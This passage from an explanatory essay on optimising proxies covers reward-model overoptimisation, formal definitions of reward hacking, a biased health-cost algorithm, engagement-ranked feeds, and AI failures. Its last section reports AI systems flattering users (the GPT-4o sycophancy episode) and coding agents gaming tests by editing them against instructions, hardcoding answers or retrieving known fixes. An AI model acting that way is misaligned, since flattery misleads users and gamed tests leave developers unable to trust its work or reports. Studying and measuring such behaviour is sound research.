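If the errors are light-tailed and independent of the value, relaxing the penalty raises true value without limit (provided that value itself has no upper limit). Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models and found that their scores looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for strings of text with unusually high scores. The best one they found for Starling 7B was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would require a divergence of 13.35 and raise average reward by less than 0.03. They couldn't search every string, and a light-tailed score doesn't prove that the error is light-tailed. The theorems show that the penalty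 wouldn't rule out the bad policies, but not that training would find them.

A designer could cap the reward, which prevents this failure but can cause another. If a stock-trading program receives the same penalty for every loss above a certain size, the penalty discourages enormous losses no more than losses just above that size.

*Better Call Reward* (2026) reports a small experiment in training a model on legal questions. Between steps 15 and 45, the proxy reward rose but accuracy on 84 test questions fell from 50% to 33%, even though the divergence stayed below 0.01. By the end of training, the answers were longer and had more citations and legal jargon. However, training software often reports divergence per token (roughly, per word). If this figure is per token, the divergence over a whole answer was much larger.

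### Means treated as ends

A learned reward can also be wrong because the program inferred the wrong reason for people's choices. If Alice picks vegetables over ice cream, an assistant may infer that she enjoys vegetables, when she actually dislikes them and eats them for her health. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) uses a three-state example to show how much damage a small confusion of this kind can do.

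The agent starts in an ordinary state with a reward of 0. To reach the goal, which has a large reward, it must pass through an intermediate state with a reward of −1. Attempts to leave the ordinary state succeed with only a small probability. From the intermediate state, the agent can go straight to the goal or stay. The goal always leads back to the ordinary state.

Suppose the goal is worth 20 and each attempt to leave the ordinary state succeeds with probability 1/15. An agent that always tries to move spends an average of 15 steps in the ordinary state, one in the intermediate state and one at the goal. It earns 19 every 17 steps, or 1.12 per step. To encourage progress, a designer gives the intermediate state a proxy reward of 2 instead of −1. Going round the cycle then earns a proxy reward of 22/17, or 1.29 per step, but staying in the intermediate state earns 2. An agent that maximises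 the proxy therefore stays there permanently and earns a true reward of −1 per step, the lowest possible.

In this case, the agent stays if the intermediate state's proxy reward is above 1.25. If only one in 100 attempts to leave the ordinary state succeeds, the threshold falls to 0.2, a hundredth of the goal's reward. The example requires that the agent can't return to the goal often and that it can stay in (or keep returning to) a state that is useful only as a step towards the goal.

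Both conditions held in the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where an agent had to climb a ladder on its way to a key. When researchers trained it with a reward learned from human feedback, it stayed on the top rung indefinitely. Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Resisting a compulsion for one minute is a step towards a cure, but a cured patient leaves. A therapist rewarded for every such minute could keep asking a patient to resist for one minute at a time and never move on to a cure.

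More comparisons don't necessarily solve the problem. People who compare two short clips of an agent's behaviour often prefer the one that ends in a more promising position. If the program treats their choices as judgments of only what happened in the clips, it records promise as reward. Marklund and colleagues prove that with unlimited comparisons of single steps, the learned reward for a state converges on how promising the state is, up to a constant, so extra data only increases the program's confidence in the wrong function. They concede that real learned rewards probably won't fit their exact definition of confusing promise with reward, and their theorem about severe misalignment covers only the three-state example.

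### Which proxies are safe to optimise

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) defines two reward functions as hackable if they rank at least one pair of policies in opposite orders. Otherwise they are unhackable, and increasing the proxy reward can never lower the true reward.

"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, though the owner would rather have the two rooms cleaned. If the robot must clean each room completely or not at all, a proxy that rewards both the attic and the bedroom is unhackable. It may score two outcomes equally when the owner prefers one, but it never reverses the owner's preference.

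The proxy is no longer safe if the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy cleans the attic half the time and does nothing else. Another cleans the attic 40% of the time and always cleans the kitchen. Their proxy scores are 0.5 and 0.4, but their values to the owner are 0.5 and 1.4.

Skalse and colleagues prove that proxies can in general be hacked, meaning that a change of policy can raise the proxy reward while lowering the true reward. Over all policies, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank every policy identically or one of them gives every policy the same score. Considering only policies that come close to the best proxy score doesn't remove the problem. If the set of policies is finite, there is always some unhackable proxy that isn't equivalent to the true reward, though it may not be one a designer would want.

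The definition is very strict, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge. A pair counts as hackable even if the two functions disagree only slightly about how two policies rank, and even if no training run would reach those policies. Policies with a low proxy score and a high true reward, such as solving climate change while learning to wash dishes, can also make a pair hackable, although they do no harm. The result therefore shows that almost no proxy is safe under every possible optimisation, but it does not show that optimising a proxy usually goes badly. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) applies the same definition to only two policies, the optimised one and a reference policy, and proves that its repaired proxy is unhackable for those two.

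*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) bases its definition of a proxy on how designers choose one. A traffic planner might pick average speed as a proxy for short commutes because the two go together when people drive normally. The definition therefore requires a proxy to correlate positively with the true reward under a reference policy. Reward hacking occurs if optimising the proxy gives a lower true reward than the reference policy does. In the paper's traffic simulation, self-driving cars learned to block the ramps onto a highway, which sped up traffic on the highway but left the cars on the ramps waiting indefinitely.

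A high correlation isn't enough to prevent this. In the three-state example, the true reward and the faulty proxy have a correlation of 0.99 under a reference policy that always tries to move, yet optimising the proxy leads to the worst possible outcome. The correlation is high because the agent rarely visits the intermediate state, where the two differ, under this policy.

Laidlaw and colleagues prove a guarantee that takes this into account. If r is the correlation, gains are measured relative to the reference policy, and each σ is a standard deviation under that policy, then:

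true gain ÷ σ(true) ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain ÷ σ(proxy) − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

The chi-squared divergence χ² measures how much more often the new policy visits certain states than the reference policy does. It is the ratio of each state's new frequency to its old one, averaged over the states the new policy visits, minus 1. The agent that stays in the intermediate state spends all its time there instead of 1/17 of it, so χ² is 16. Its proxy gain is 0.71, or 0.15 standard deviations, which is less than the formula's square-root term of 0.60. The formula therefore allows a true loss of up to 2.14, and the actual loss is 2.12.

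This suggests penalising the optimiser for visiting unfamiliar states, whereas the usual KL penalty only compares how the two policies act in each state. Laidlaw and colleagues simulated traffic, a pandemic and the glucose levels of diabetic patients, and trained a language model. The table gives the true reward under each method (higher is better, with traffic and glucose in thousands).

| Setting | Reference policy | No penalty | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on visits | Trained on the true reward |
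|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −1 × 2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | Not tested |

The glucose simulation shows why the states matter. The proxy put weight on the cost of insulin, so the policy learned to give slightly less insulin at each step. Each action was close to what the reference policy would have done, but the small reductions added up until glucose was far outside the healthy range.

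The penalty on visits achieved most of the possible improvement for traffic and glucose, but only about a ninth of it for the pandemic. Keeping a policy near familiar states rules out much better policies that visit other states. The table also somewhat overstates how well the methods work, because it reports each method's results with the penalty size that did best on the true reward. A designer who could measure the true reward that well might not need the proxy. The theorem gives a recommended size, but calculating it requires the correlation r, which the designer has to estimate.

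This definition counts a policy as reward hacking whether it is slightly worse than the reference or ruins everything. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) separate these cases with two baselines like those in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, except that the milder baseline is what would happen if nobody deployed an agent. They interpret a catastrophe as the undoing of benefits that people had already achieved.

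### Rise-and-fall curves

Gao and colleagues made the first careful measurements of how true reward changes as optimisation of a learned proxy increases. Asking people to judge every response would have been too expensive, so a large "gold" reward model played the part of the people. They trained smaller proxy models on its comparisons, optimised language models against the proxies, and then checked the results with the gold model. In one method, called best-of-n, a program generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The other method was reinforcement learning. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gold scores followed these curves:

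best-of-n: d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: d × (α − β × log d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy. If α is 1 and β is 0.25 in the best-of-n formula, the gold score rises to 1 at d = 2, which corresponds to picking the best of about 150 responses, and falls back to 0 at d = 4. The researchers chose this formula using results for n up to 1,000, then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. Larger proxy models had a smaller β, so they could be optimised further before the gold score started to fall. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance.

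Independent, normally distributed noise can't explain the fall, because it only makes the gold score rise more slowly than the proxy score. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to the extremal mechanism, in which responses become unlike those the proxy learned from. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the error depends on the value, so the features that earn undeserved reward also make responses worse. These explanations are compatible, and neither group tested which matters more. The experiments also can't detect mistakes by the people giving the labels, because the gold model is right by definition.

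*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for overoptimisation in reinforcement learning also fits methods that train directly on comparisons, with no separate reward model. The problem therefore doesn't come from the optimiser having a separate model to exploit.

The pattern is still common in 2026. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) trained a model on medical questions with rewards based on a written list of criteria. On other medical questions, the model's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the proxy rose to 72%. In a science version, the score fell 22 points from its peak. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a search agent that earned separate points for searching, citing sources and using the right format. Its training reward was about 0.50 while the share of answers exactly matching the correct ones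 fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. Allowing longer answers didn't help, because the agent could still earn the points without answering correctly.

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a proxy that overrates every response by the same amount still ranks them perfectly, so picking the highest-scoring response from a larger set does no harm. It also describes an analysis by Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in which true reward can rise throughout, fall from the start, or fall and then recover. A designer therefore can't assume that early improvement will lead to a later peak, or that an early decline will continue.

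A rising true score can also hide a problem. *CriticHack* (2026) studied robots trained with rewards from models that judge images or video. The robots completed more tasks as training went on, but one kind of failure also became more common. The researchers found this failure, which a graph of overall success would have hidden, by checking the simulator's record of where things were.

### Stopping early

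If true reward rises before it falls, the obvious remedy is to stop training near the peak. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) tests a rule that stops training before the proxy and the true reward could start to conflict, given how far apart they are. The rule prevented true reward from falling in every test. But because it has to allow for the worst case, it often stopped too soon, losing an average of 10% to 44% of the reward, depending on the environment.

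A KL penalty may have the same effect as stopping training early. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, changing the penalty affected where training ended on the curve of gold score against KL divergence, but didn't raise the gold score at any given divergence. They warn that this could depend on their training settings.

It would help to know beforehand how much optimisation a proxy can take. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit from the amount of data behind it:

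gain in true reward ≤ σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

K is the allowed divergence, M is the number of comparisons, p is the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt, and σ is the standard deviation of true reward among responses. The comparisons contain limited information about which responses are good. Once K exceeds the logarithm, the optimiser has used up that information, and further optimisation risks following the proxy's errors.

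If every response is relevant, 600 comparisons support a divergence of about 7.1 and a gain of at most 3.8σ. With 300,000 comparisons, the divergence rises to 13.3 and the maximum gain to 5.2σ, so 500 times as much data raises the maximum gain by only 37%. If just 1% of responses are relevant, 300,000 comparisons support a divergence of 8.7.

To test the predicted effect of data, Aouad and colleagues trained proxies on the judgements of a large reward model. The best achievable gain grew with the square root of log M, as predicted, although log M fitted almost as well for the smallest proxies. Their test of how far to optimise was weaker because they chose among at most 8,192 responses, which limits the divergence to about 8. They also didn't train a policy or use human judgements. The formula assumes that the rewards of different responses are independent, so a comparison gives no information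 about similar responses.

Developers can also collect new comparisons during training and refit the proxy. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting the same amount of optimisation into k rounds, with a new proxy for each, adds β × d × log k to the final gold score. Each doubling of the number of rounds therefore adds the same amount. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) likewise reports that retraining slows the decline but brings smaller gains each time. Retraining also can't correct errors that people make in every round, such as preferring answers that merely sound confident.

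A designer often finds the peak by checking progress with a better measure that the optimiser doesn't use. The city could use its household audits for this and stop adjusting taxes when the audited wealth gap stops narrowing. But if it audits hundreds of tax schedules and keeps the one with the best result, the audit has become a proxy too, and that schedule will have won partly through luck in which households were sampled. The city would need to audit a fresh sample of households to find out how good the schedule is.

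## Failures in health care and social media

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) found that software American health systems use to choose patients for extra care was passing over many sick black patients. The audit compared the software's scores for nearly 50,000 patients at a large academic hospital with a better measure, records of how ill those patients turned out to be.

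### Health costs as a measure of need

The value in this case is giving care to the people who need it most. Health systems run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so health systems use software to help choose the patients. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people in the United States each year.

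The software ranks patients by how much it predicts their medical care will cost in the coming year. It uses data from the previous year's insurance claims, including age, diagnoses, medications and past costs, but not race. At the hospital in the study, patients in the top 3% of scores qualified for the programme automatically. For the rest of the top 45%, the patients' doctors decided.

Cost looked like a sensible proxy for need. Sicker people generally need and receive more care, insurers already record every payment, and one purpose of the programmes is to save money. Cost was also the usual choice. When the Society of Actuaries evaluated the ten most widely used algorithms, it judged them by how accurately they predicted costs.

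The developers trained the software to predict cost, which it did well for both groups. At the median score, black patients went on to cost an average of $5,147 and white patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the averages were $35,541 and $34,059. With cost as the outcome, the software would therefore have come close to passing the calibration test from the COMPAS dispute.

But black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score, with more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia. At the cut-off for automatic enrolment, black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, 26% more than the average of 3.8 for white patients.

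The reason is that black patients received less care for the same illness. Among people with the same number of chronic conditions, black patients' care cost an average of $1,801 less per year. Suppose, for illustration, that each condition leads to $2,000 of care for a white patient and $1,600 for a black patient. A predicted cost of $8,000 then corresponds to four conditions for a white patient and five for a black patient. Any tool that predicts cost correctly will give these two patients the same score.

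All the patients had insurance, so lack of coverage can't explain the difference. Obermeyer and colleagues point to other obstacles that come with poverty, such as transport and childcare, and to patients' distrust of doctors and doctors' bias. They cite a trial that randomly assigned black patients to black or white doctors. Those with black doctors took up more preventive care.

The software gave Black patients fewer places than their illness warranted, but an audit that compared only selection rates could easily have missed this. Black patients made up 12% of the sample and 17.7% of those who qualified automatically, so an auditor might have concluded that the software favoured them. They were also sicker on average, with 1.9 active chronic conditions compared with 1.2 for white patients.

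### Replacing cost with illness

Obermeyer and colleagues tested how much the target mattered by training three new predictors in the same way, each with a different target. The table describes the 3% of patients that each predictor scored highest. Avoidable costs are those from emergency visits and hospital stays.

| Target | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
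|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled black patients' share of the group, from 14.1% to 26.7%. The patients it selected accounted for a smaller share of total costs, but the two predictors did almost equally well at finding patients with avoidable costs. Avoidable costs matter more to a health system that wants to save money, because these programmes work mainly by preventing emergencies.

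The paper's abstract reports a larger effect, with black patients' share rising from 17.7% to 46.5% if the disparity were removed. That figure comes from a simulation that replaced white patients above the cut-off with sicker black patients below it until the two were equally ill. The simulation used the illnesses patients turned out to have, which no predictor could know beforehand. It also didn't bring in white patients from below the cut-off, although some were probably sicker than people above it. The 26.7% is therefore a better guide to what a new target would achieve.

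Doctors made many of the final decisions, but they do not seem to have corrected the software's mistakes. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were black. Picking at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and the difference could easily be due to chance. If the patients with the most predicted illness had been picked at each level of the score, the figure would have been 26.9%.

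When the researchers contacted the manufacturer, it repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then kept the data and the training process but replaced cost with an index that combined predictions of health and cost. This reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

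That is a large improvement in scores for such a simple change, but it doesn't show that anyone's health got better. The number of chronic conditions is also a proxy. People usually have to see a doctor to get a diagnosis, and black patients in the sample made fewer outpatient visits than white patients (4.3 a year compared with 4.9) despite being sicker, so the count may understate how ill black patients are. The study also did not test health systems' assumption that the sickest patients benefit most from the programme.

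Later work has tried to catch such mistakes before anyone uses the software. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* calls the problem label bias and has developers ask whether the prediction target is an appropriate proxy for patients' needs or outcomes. Kusner and Loftus (2020), in *The long road to fairer algorithms*, recommend drawing a diagram of causes, for instance that race affects access to care, which affects cost. If the data don't include access, developers should work out how much it could be distorting the result. They warn that the data usually can't identify the right diagram, so choosing one still depends on someone who knows how patients get care.

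The bias in this case came from using cost as the feature. Predicting cost more accurately would not have removed it, and it did not result from anyone manipulating the number. Optimising the proxy was still useful, though much less so for black patients than for white ones. The top 3% of patients by predicted cost had 10.5% of the active chronic conditions, while a random 3% would have had about 3%.

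### Engagement as a measure of welfare

On social media, the value is users' welfare, and the feature used as its proxy is engagement, meaning what people click, like, share, reply to or linger over. In April 2023, for example, Twitter ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement, including whether a user would reply to a tweet or stay on it for at least two minutes.

The justification for using engagement as a proxy is the revealed-choice account of welfare, which holds that if people engage with a post, they presumably want to see it. Engagement data is also plentiful, while few users answer surveys. Engagement is profitable too. ProMarket's *How Toxic Content Drives User Engagement on Social Media* (2025) explains that most platforms' revenue comes from advertising, so they need people to view or click on as many advertisements as possible. In Twitter's own randomised tests, people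 spent more time on the platform with engagement ranking than with a feed that showed the newest tweets first.

Facebook tried to improve on this measure in 2018. Until then, it had ranked posts by signals such as how many people reacted to, commented on or shared them. In *Bringing People Closer Together*, Mosseri (2018) announced that the company would favour posts that led to "meaningful interactions", such as a friend asking for advice, and would show less from publishers and businesses. According to TechCentral, Mark Zuckerberg expected people to spend less time on Facebook as a result but to find the time more valuable, so the company was openly prepared to do worse on its old measure for the sake of welfare.

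The new feature still consisted of comments, reactions and shares, and arguments produce many of all three. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) describes a complaint that the head of the publisher BuzzFeed sent to Facebook that autumn. A BuzzFeed post about things white people are guilty of saying had received 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people attacking the post or arguing about race, while BuzzFeed's articles on self-care and animals had trouble getting noticed. He told Facebook that this gave publishers a reason to produce more divisive material. Facebook's researchers wrote in internal memos that the change was making the feed "an angrier place", according to CJR's *Journal series reveals concerns, inaction at Facebook* (2021).

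The weights Facebook gave to reactions made this worse. Merril and Oremus (2021), in *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’*, found that from 2017 Facebook counted each emoji reaction, including the angry face, as five likes, so 100 angry reactions earned a post as many points as 500 likes. *How Facebook Fills the Feed* describes internal research from 2018 that found posts with many angry reactions were more likely to contain misinformation and toxic content. Reducing the angry reaction's weight limited the spread of such posts, and Facebook eventually cut it to zero.

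According to the News Media Alliance's *The Facebook Files Reveal Direct Knowledge of Harmful Policies and Practices*, a Facebook spokesman replied that the company's ranking changes were not to blame for "the world's divisions". The alliance represents publishers, whose reach the 2018 change reduced. The memos are good evidence of what Facebook's researchers believed, but they reached the public in extracts, which don't show how much anger the change added.

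### What Twitter users said they wanted

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, measured the gap from outside the company. In February 2023, they recruited 806 American Twitter users, who installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets Twitter's ranking would have shown each person. The researchers separately collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then saw all the tweets in random order and, for each one, answered questions about the author's emotions, their own emotions, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

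The table shows how the engagement feed differed from the newest-first feed, in standard deviations. The researchers asked about partisanship, hostility and the two political sides only for political tweets.

| Participants' ratings | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Happiness felt by the reader | +0.12 | |
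| Partisanship | | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards the other side | | +0.24 |
| Reader's view of the other side | | −0.17 |
| Reader's view of their own side | | +0.08 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets | +0.06 | −0.18 |

If the ratings followed a bell curve, a political tweet from the engagement feed would express more anger than one from the newest-first feed about 70% of the time. The reader would prefer the tweet from the engagement feed about 45% of the time. The two feeds therefore differ much more in anger than in what people wanted.

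Engagement partly reflects what users want, since across all tweets they slightly preferred the ones that Twitter's ranking chose. For political tweets, however, they preferred the newest ones to those the ranking chose. The researchers had expected the engagement feed to make people happier and less angry, sad or anxious, because platforms test whether users keep coming back. The feed did make readers happier, but it also made them angrier, sadder and more anxious.

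The newest-first feed contains only accounts that people chose to follow, so those choices alone don't explain the anger. But Twitter's ranking influences whom people follow over the years, so the comparison doesn't fully separate the effects of ranking from those of users' choices. The participants were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general.

Milli and colleagues then simulated a different feed. They took the roughly twenty tweets that each person had rated and gave each tweet 1 point if the person wanted to see more like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they didn't. The new feed kept each person's ten highest-scoring tweets. Compared with Twitter's ranking, it had less anger, sadness and anxiety, more happiness, and less partisan content.

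The feed ranked by what users said they wanted also had less hostility, but almost all of the reduction was in attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common, and there were fewer tweets from people on the other side. What users say they want is a proxy too, and it may leave out things they would value on reflection or that matter to everyone else, such as hearing from opponents. Breaking ties between equally wanted tweets in favour of the less hostile ones greatly reduced hostile content without showing readers more from their own side.

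Nobody used the simulated feed, and about half of the tweets it could choose from were ones Twitter had picked because it predicted users would engage with them. A real platform might do better, because it could search millions of posts for ones that are civil and that users want. But it would also optimise much harder for survey answers than the simulation did, which could make those answers a worse guide to what users value.

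Milli and colleagues describe a workshop at which 18 experts from seven large platforms agreed that many platforms already build predictions of survey responses into their rankings, and that this can make users more likely to return. Rankings still depend mostly on engagement, partly because survey answers are scarce and harder to predict.

### Experiments on live feeds

Northwestern (2026) describes an experiment that changed what people saw while they used a platform. It compared an engagement feed, a newest-first feed, and a third feed designed to show less from people who post constantly, fewer toxic posts and more constructive dialogue. The researchers analysed about 20 million posts over two months and surveyed participants every week. The third feed reduced exposure to toxic content, and people enjoyed the platform as much as before. Milli and colleagues cite an experiment by Piccardi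 and colleagues in which moving hostile political posts down the feed on Twitter did not reduce how often users liked and shared posts. If these results hold up, a platform can remove a good deal of hostility without losing much of what it measures.

It is less clear that a different feed changes what people think. Milli and colleagues found small effects on how readers felt about each political side immediately after reading a tweet. They contrast this with a 2023 study of Facebook and Instagram by Guess and colleagues, which found that the ranking algorithm had no significant effect on people's general feelings towards the other side. That study measured feelings between two weeks and three months after the experiment began. The results are compatible, because a tweet can annoy someone briefly without changing how they feel about the other side in general.

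An experiment that changes a few people's feeds also leaves the rest of the platform unchanged. BuzzFeed would still have had its reason to write divisive posts, and participants would still have seen posts from people who had learned what gets attention. *Ranking for Engagement* (Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio, 2025) studies this feedback between ranking and behaviour in a theoretical model. The null result is therefore weak evidence about what would happen if a platform changed everybody's feed, but it counts against the claim that changing one person's feed for a few months makes them much less hostile. The stronger complaint against engagement ranking is that it shows people political posts they don't want to see.

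In this case, the fault seems to lie in both the feature and the optimisation. Engagement doesn't distinguish between posts that people value and posts that provoke them, so it would be a flawed measure even if a platform published it without using it to rank posts. Ranking by engagement selects the posts that provoke the most replies and rewards publishers for writing more of them. How much each contributes is uncertain, because Milli and colleagues compared only one strength of engagement ranking with none. To test whether welfare rises and then falls, as in the recommender model with four attributes, a platform would have to vary how heavily it ranks by engagement and survey users at each level.

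## Failures in trained AI models

Most people think the aim of the racing game CoastRunners is to finish the boat race quickly and ahead of the other players. But the game gives points only for hitting targets along the course, not for progress round it. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that researchers trained to raise its score because they assumed the score would reflect how well it raced. The agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing, and it drove in circles there, knocking them over each time. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but without having to finish the course, it scored 20% higher on average than human players.

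The score was probably a decent proxy for human players, because someone trying to win drives along the course and hits targets on the way. DeepMind (2020) attributes the failure to a reward for intermediate steps that was not "potential-based". In the simplest potential-based reward, each move earns the change in some measure of the state, such as how far along the course the boat is. These changes cancel around a loop, as the yearly changes did for the city that fell and then recovered, so circling would have earned nothing.

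OpenAI suggested that a very small amount of human feedback might have stopped the agent from circling. Developers now use human feedback to train chatbots, but this method has also failed, though differently.

### User approval and user benefit

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT, three days after completing the release. The intended value was benefit to users, and one of the proxies for it was their approval. OpenAI admits in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the updated model tried to please users by flattering them, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse.

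OpenAI trains its chat models with several reward signals, including ones for correctness, helpfulness and safety. The April 2025 update to GPT-4o added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. This signal is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes the update's combined changes weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

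This can happen even if no signal gets worse. In a made-up example, the primary signal gives a frank answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings give them 0.5 and 0.9. If the user ratings have a fifth of the weight in the total reward, the frank answer scores higher, 0.74 to 0.66. At half the weight, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.75 to 0.65.

OpenAI's update also included fresher data and changes to memory, and each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's account was an early assessment and describes no experiment that removed one change at a time, so it doesn't show how much of the flattery came from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

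Before the release, OpenAI ran offline evaluations, which test a model on prepared sets of questions. The results generally looked good, but none of the evaluations OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which compares versions of a product on live users, and the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released the update because of the users' response and later called this the wrong decision.

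The A/B test was poorly suited to detecting the problem because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, which training had just rewarded. The city would make the same mistake if it evaluated its deposit tax by measuring deposits.

OpenAI has since committed to blocking releases over behaviour problems even when A/B results look good, testing for sycophancy before each release, and giving expert testers' impressions more weight. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and planned to weight long-term satisfaction heavily instead. That should be a better proxy, since someone who quits a job on a chatbot's encouragement may feel differently about the advice a few months later. But a user who never finds out that the advice was bad will stay satisfied with it.

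Later models still shift their estimates towards what users believe. In *CheatBench*, Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked nine models for the probability of uncertain events, with and without a sign of what the user believed or had invested in. The sycophancy score is how far the estimate moves towards the user's position, as a percentage of the furthest it could move. A model that goes from 40% to 46% has moved 6 of a possible 60 points, so it scores 10. The nine models scored between 9 and 35. The score covers only one form of sycophancy, so a model could score low and still give users' writing undeserved praise.

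### Passing tests and working software

Developers often judge code by automated tests, each of which runs the program on some input and checks the result. Passing the tests is a proxy for working correctly, and a program can pass without working correctly. If the only test for a program that identifies primes is whether it calls 7 prime, a program that calls every number prime will pass.

To measure how often models exploit tests, *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) changes tests so that they contradict the instructions. One task asks for a function that counts the numbers in a range that are divisible by, say, 3 and have as many even digits as odd ones. Two numbers between 10 and 20 qualify, 12 and 18, but the researchers changed a test to require an answer of three. A model that follows the instructions has to fail the changed test, so every pass is a sign of gaming.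 The researchers told the models to stop and point out faulty tests.

GPT-5 passed 76% of the repair tasks on real software projects in which one expected result was wrong, and 54% of those in which the tests contradicted one another. It passed only 2.9% of short, self-contained problems with one wrong expected result. Some models edited the tests, although they were instructed not to. Others wrote code that recognised the test and returned a special answer for it.

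These rates depend heavily on the set-up. On short problems with contradictory tests, stricter instructions cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 92% to 1%, but on the real projects they cut it only from 66% to 54%. Letting the model flag a faulty task and quit lowered the 54% to 9%, so much of GPT-5's cheating seems to have happened because it had no accepted way to give up. The same option reduced cheating much less in Claude Opus 4.1.

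Contradictory tests are unusual, but a model can also game correct tests. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks, ranging from a file reader to an operating system. The agents could see tests of each feature in isolation, while hidden tests combined the same features as a real user would. For a database, the visible tests might check joining tables and grouping rows separately, while a hidden test does both in one query.

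Nearly every agent came close to a perfect score on the visible tests. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, scored 43 to 48 percentage points lower on the hidden tests than on the visible ones. In an extreme case, an agent was asked to write a compiler, which translates programs into a form that a computer can run. It produced 2,900 lines of code that looked up the answers to the visible tests. The gap grew with the size of the task. Among the worst tenth of runs, it widened by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in the amount of code, although size explained only about a fifth of the variation.

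Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, which seems too strong. An agent that tried to make the features work together and failed would show the same gap as one that never tried. Such failures may explain why weaker models had larger gaps. The cause hardly matters to someone who only wants to know whether the software works, because the visible tests were misleading either way.

*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reports further rates from METR, which evaluates AI models, and Cursor, which makes a coding tool. *CheatBench* also has a software category, in which the agent is supposed to work out its own fix, but a human programmer's fix is still in the project's history.

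| Measured by | What counted as gaming | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues, 2025 | Passing tests that contradict the instructions | GPT-5: 54% to 76% of repair tasks |
| METR, early 2026 | Trying to game the task | Claude Opus 4.6: about 80% of attempts |
| Cursor, June 2026 | Retrieving a known solution | Claude Opus 4.8: 63% of successes |
| Phan and colleagues, September 2026 | Seeking the existing fix | Nine agents: 0% to 68% of tasks |

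These figures can't show a trend, because each is a share of something different. For example, Cursor counted only successful runs, while Phan and colleagues counted a task if the agent cheated in any recorded attempt at it. The acts they counted also differ. Someone whose software is broken may be delighted if an agent finds a published fix, but that success is weak evidence of whether the agent could have written one.

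A model that rarely cheats on one kind of task may cheat often on others. GPT-6 Sol never sought the existing fix in the software category of *CheatBench*, but its average cheating rate across all ten categories was 72%. Overall averages ranged from 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok 4.7. Phan and colleagues warn that a low score shows only that an agent did not take the opportunities they planted.

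Researchers also disagree about whether more capable models cheat more. Zhong and colleagues found that they generally do, with newer Claude models as an exception, while Zhao and colleagues found smaller gaps in stronger models. Both could be right, since a stronger model may be better both at spotting a way around an impossible test and at writing a database that works.

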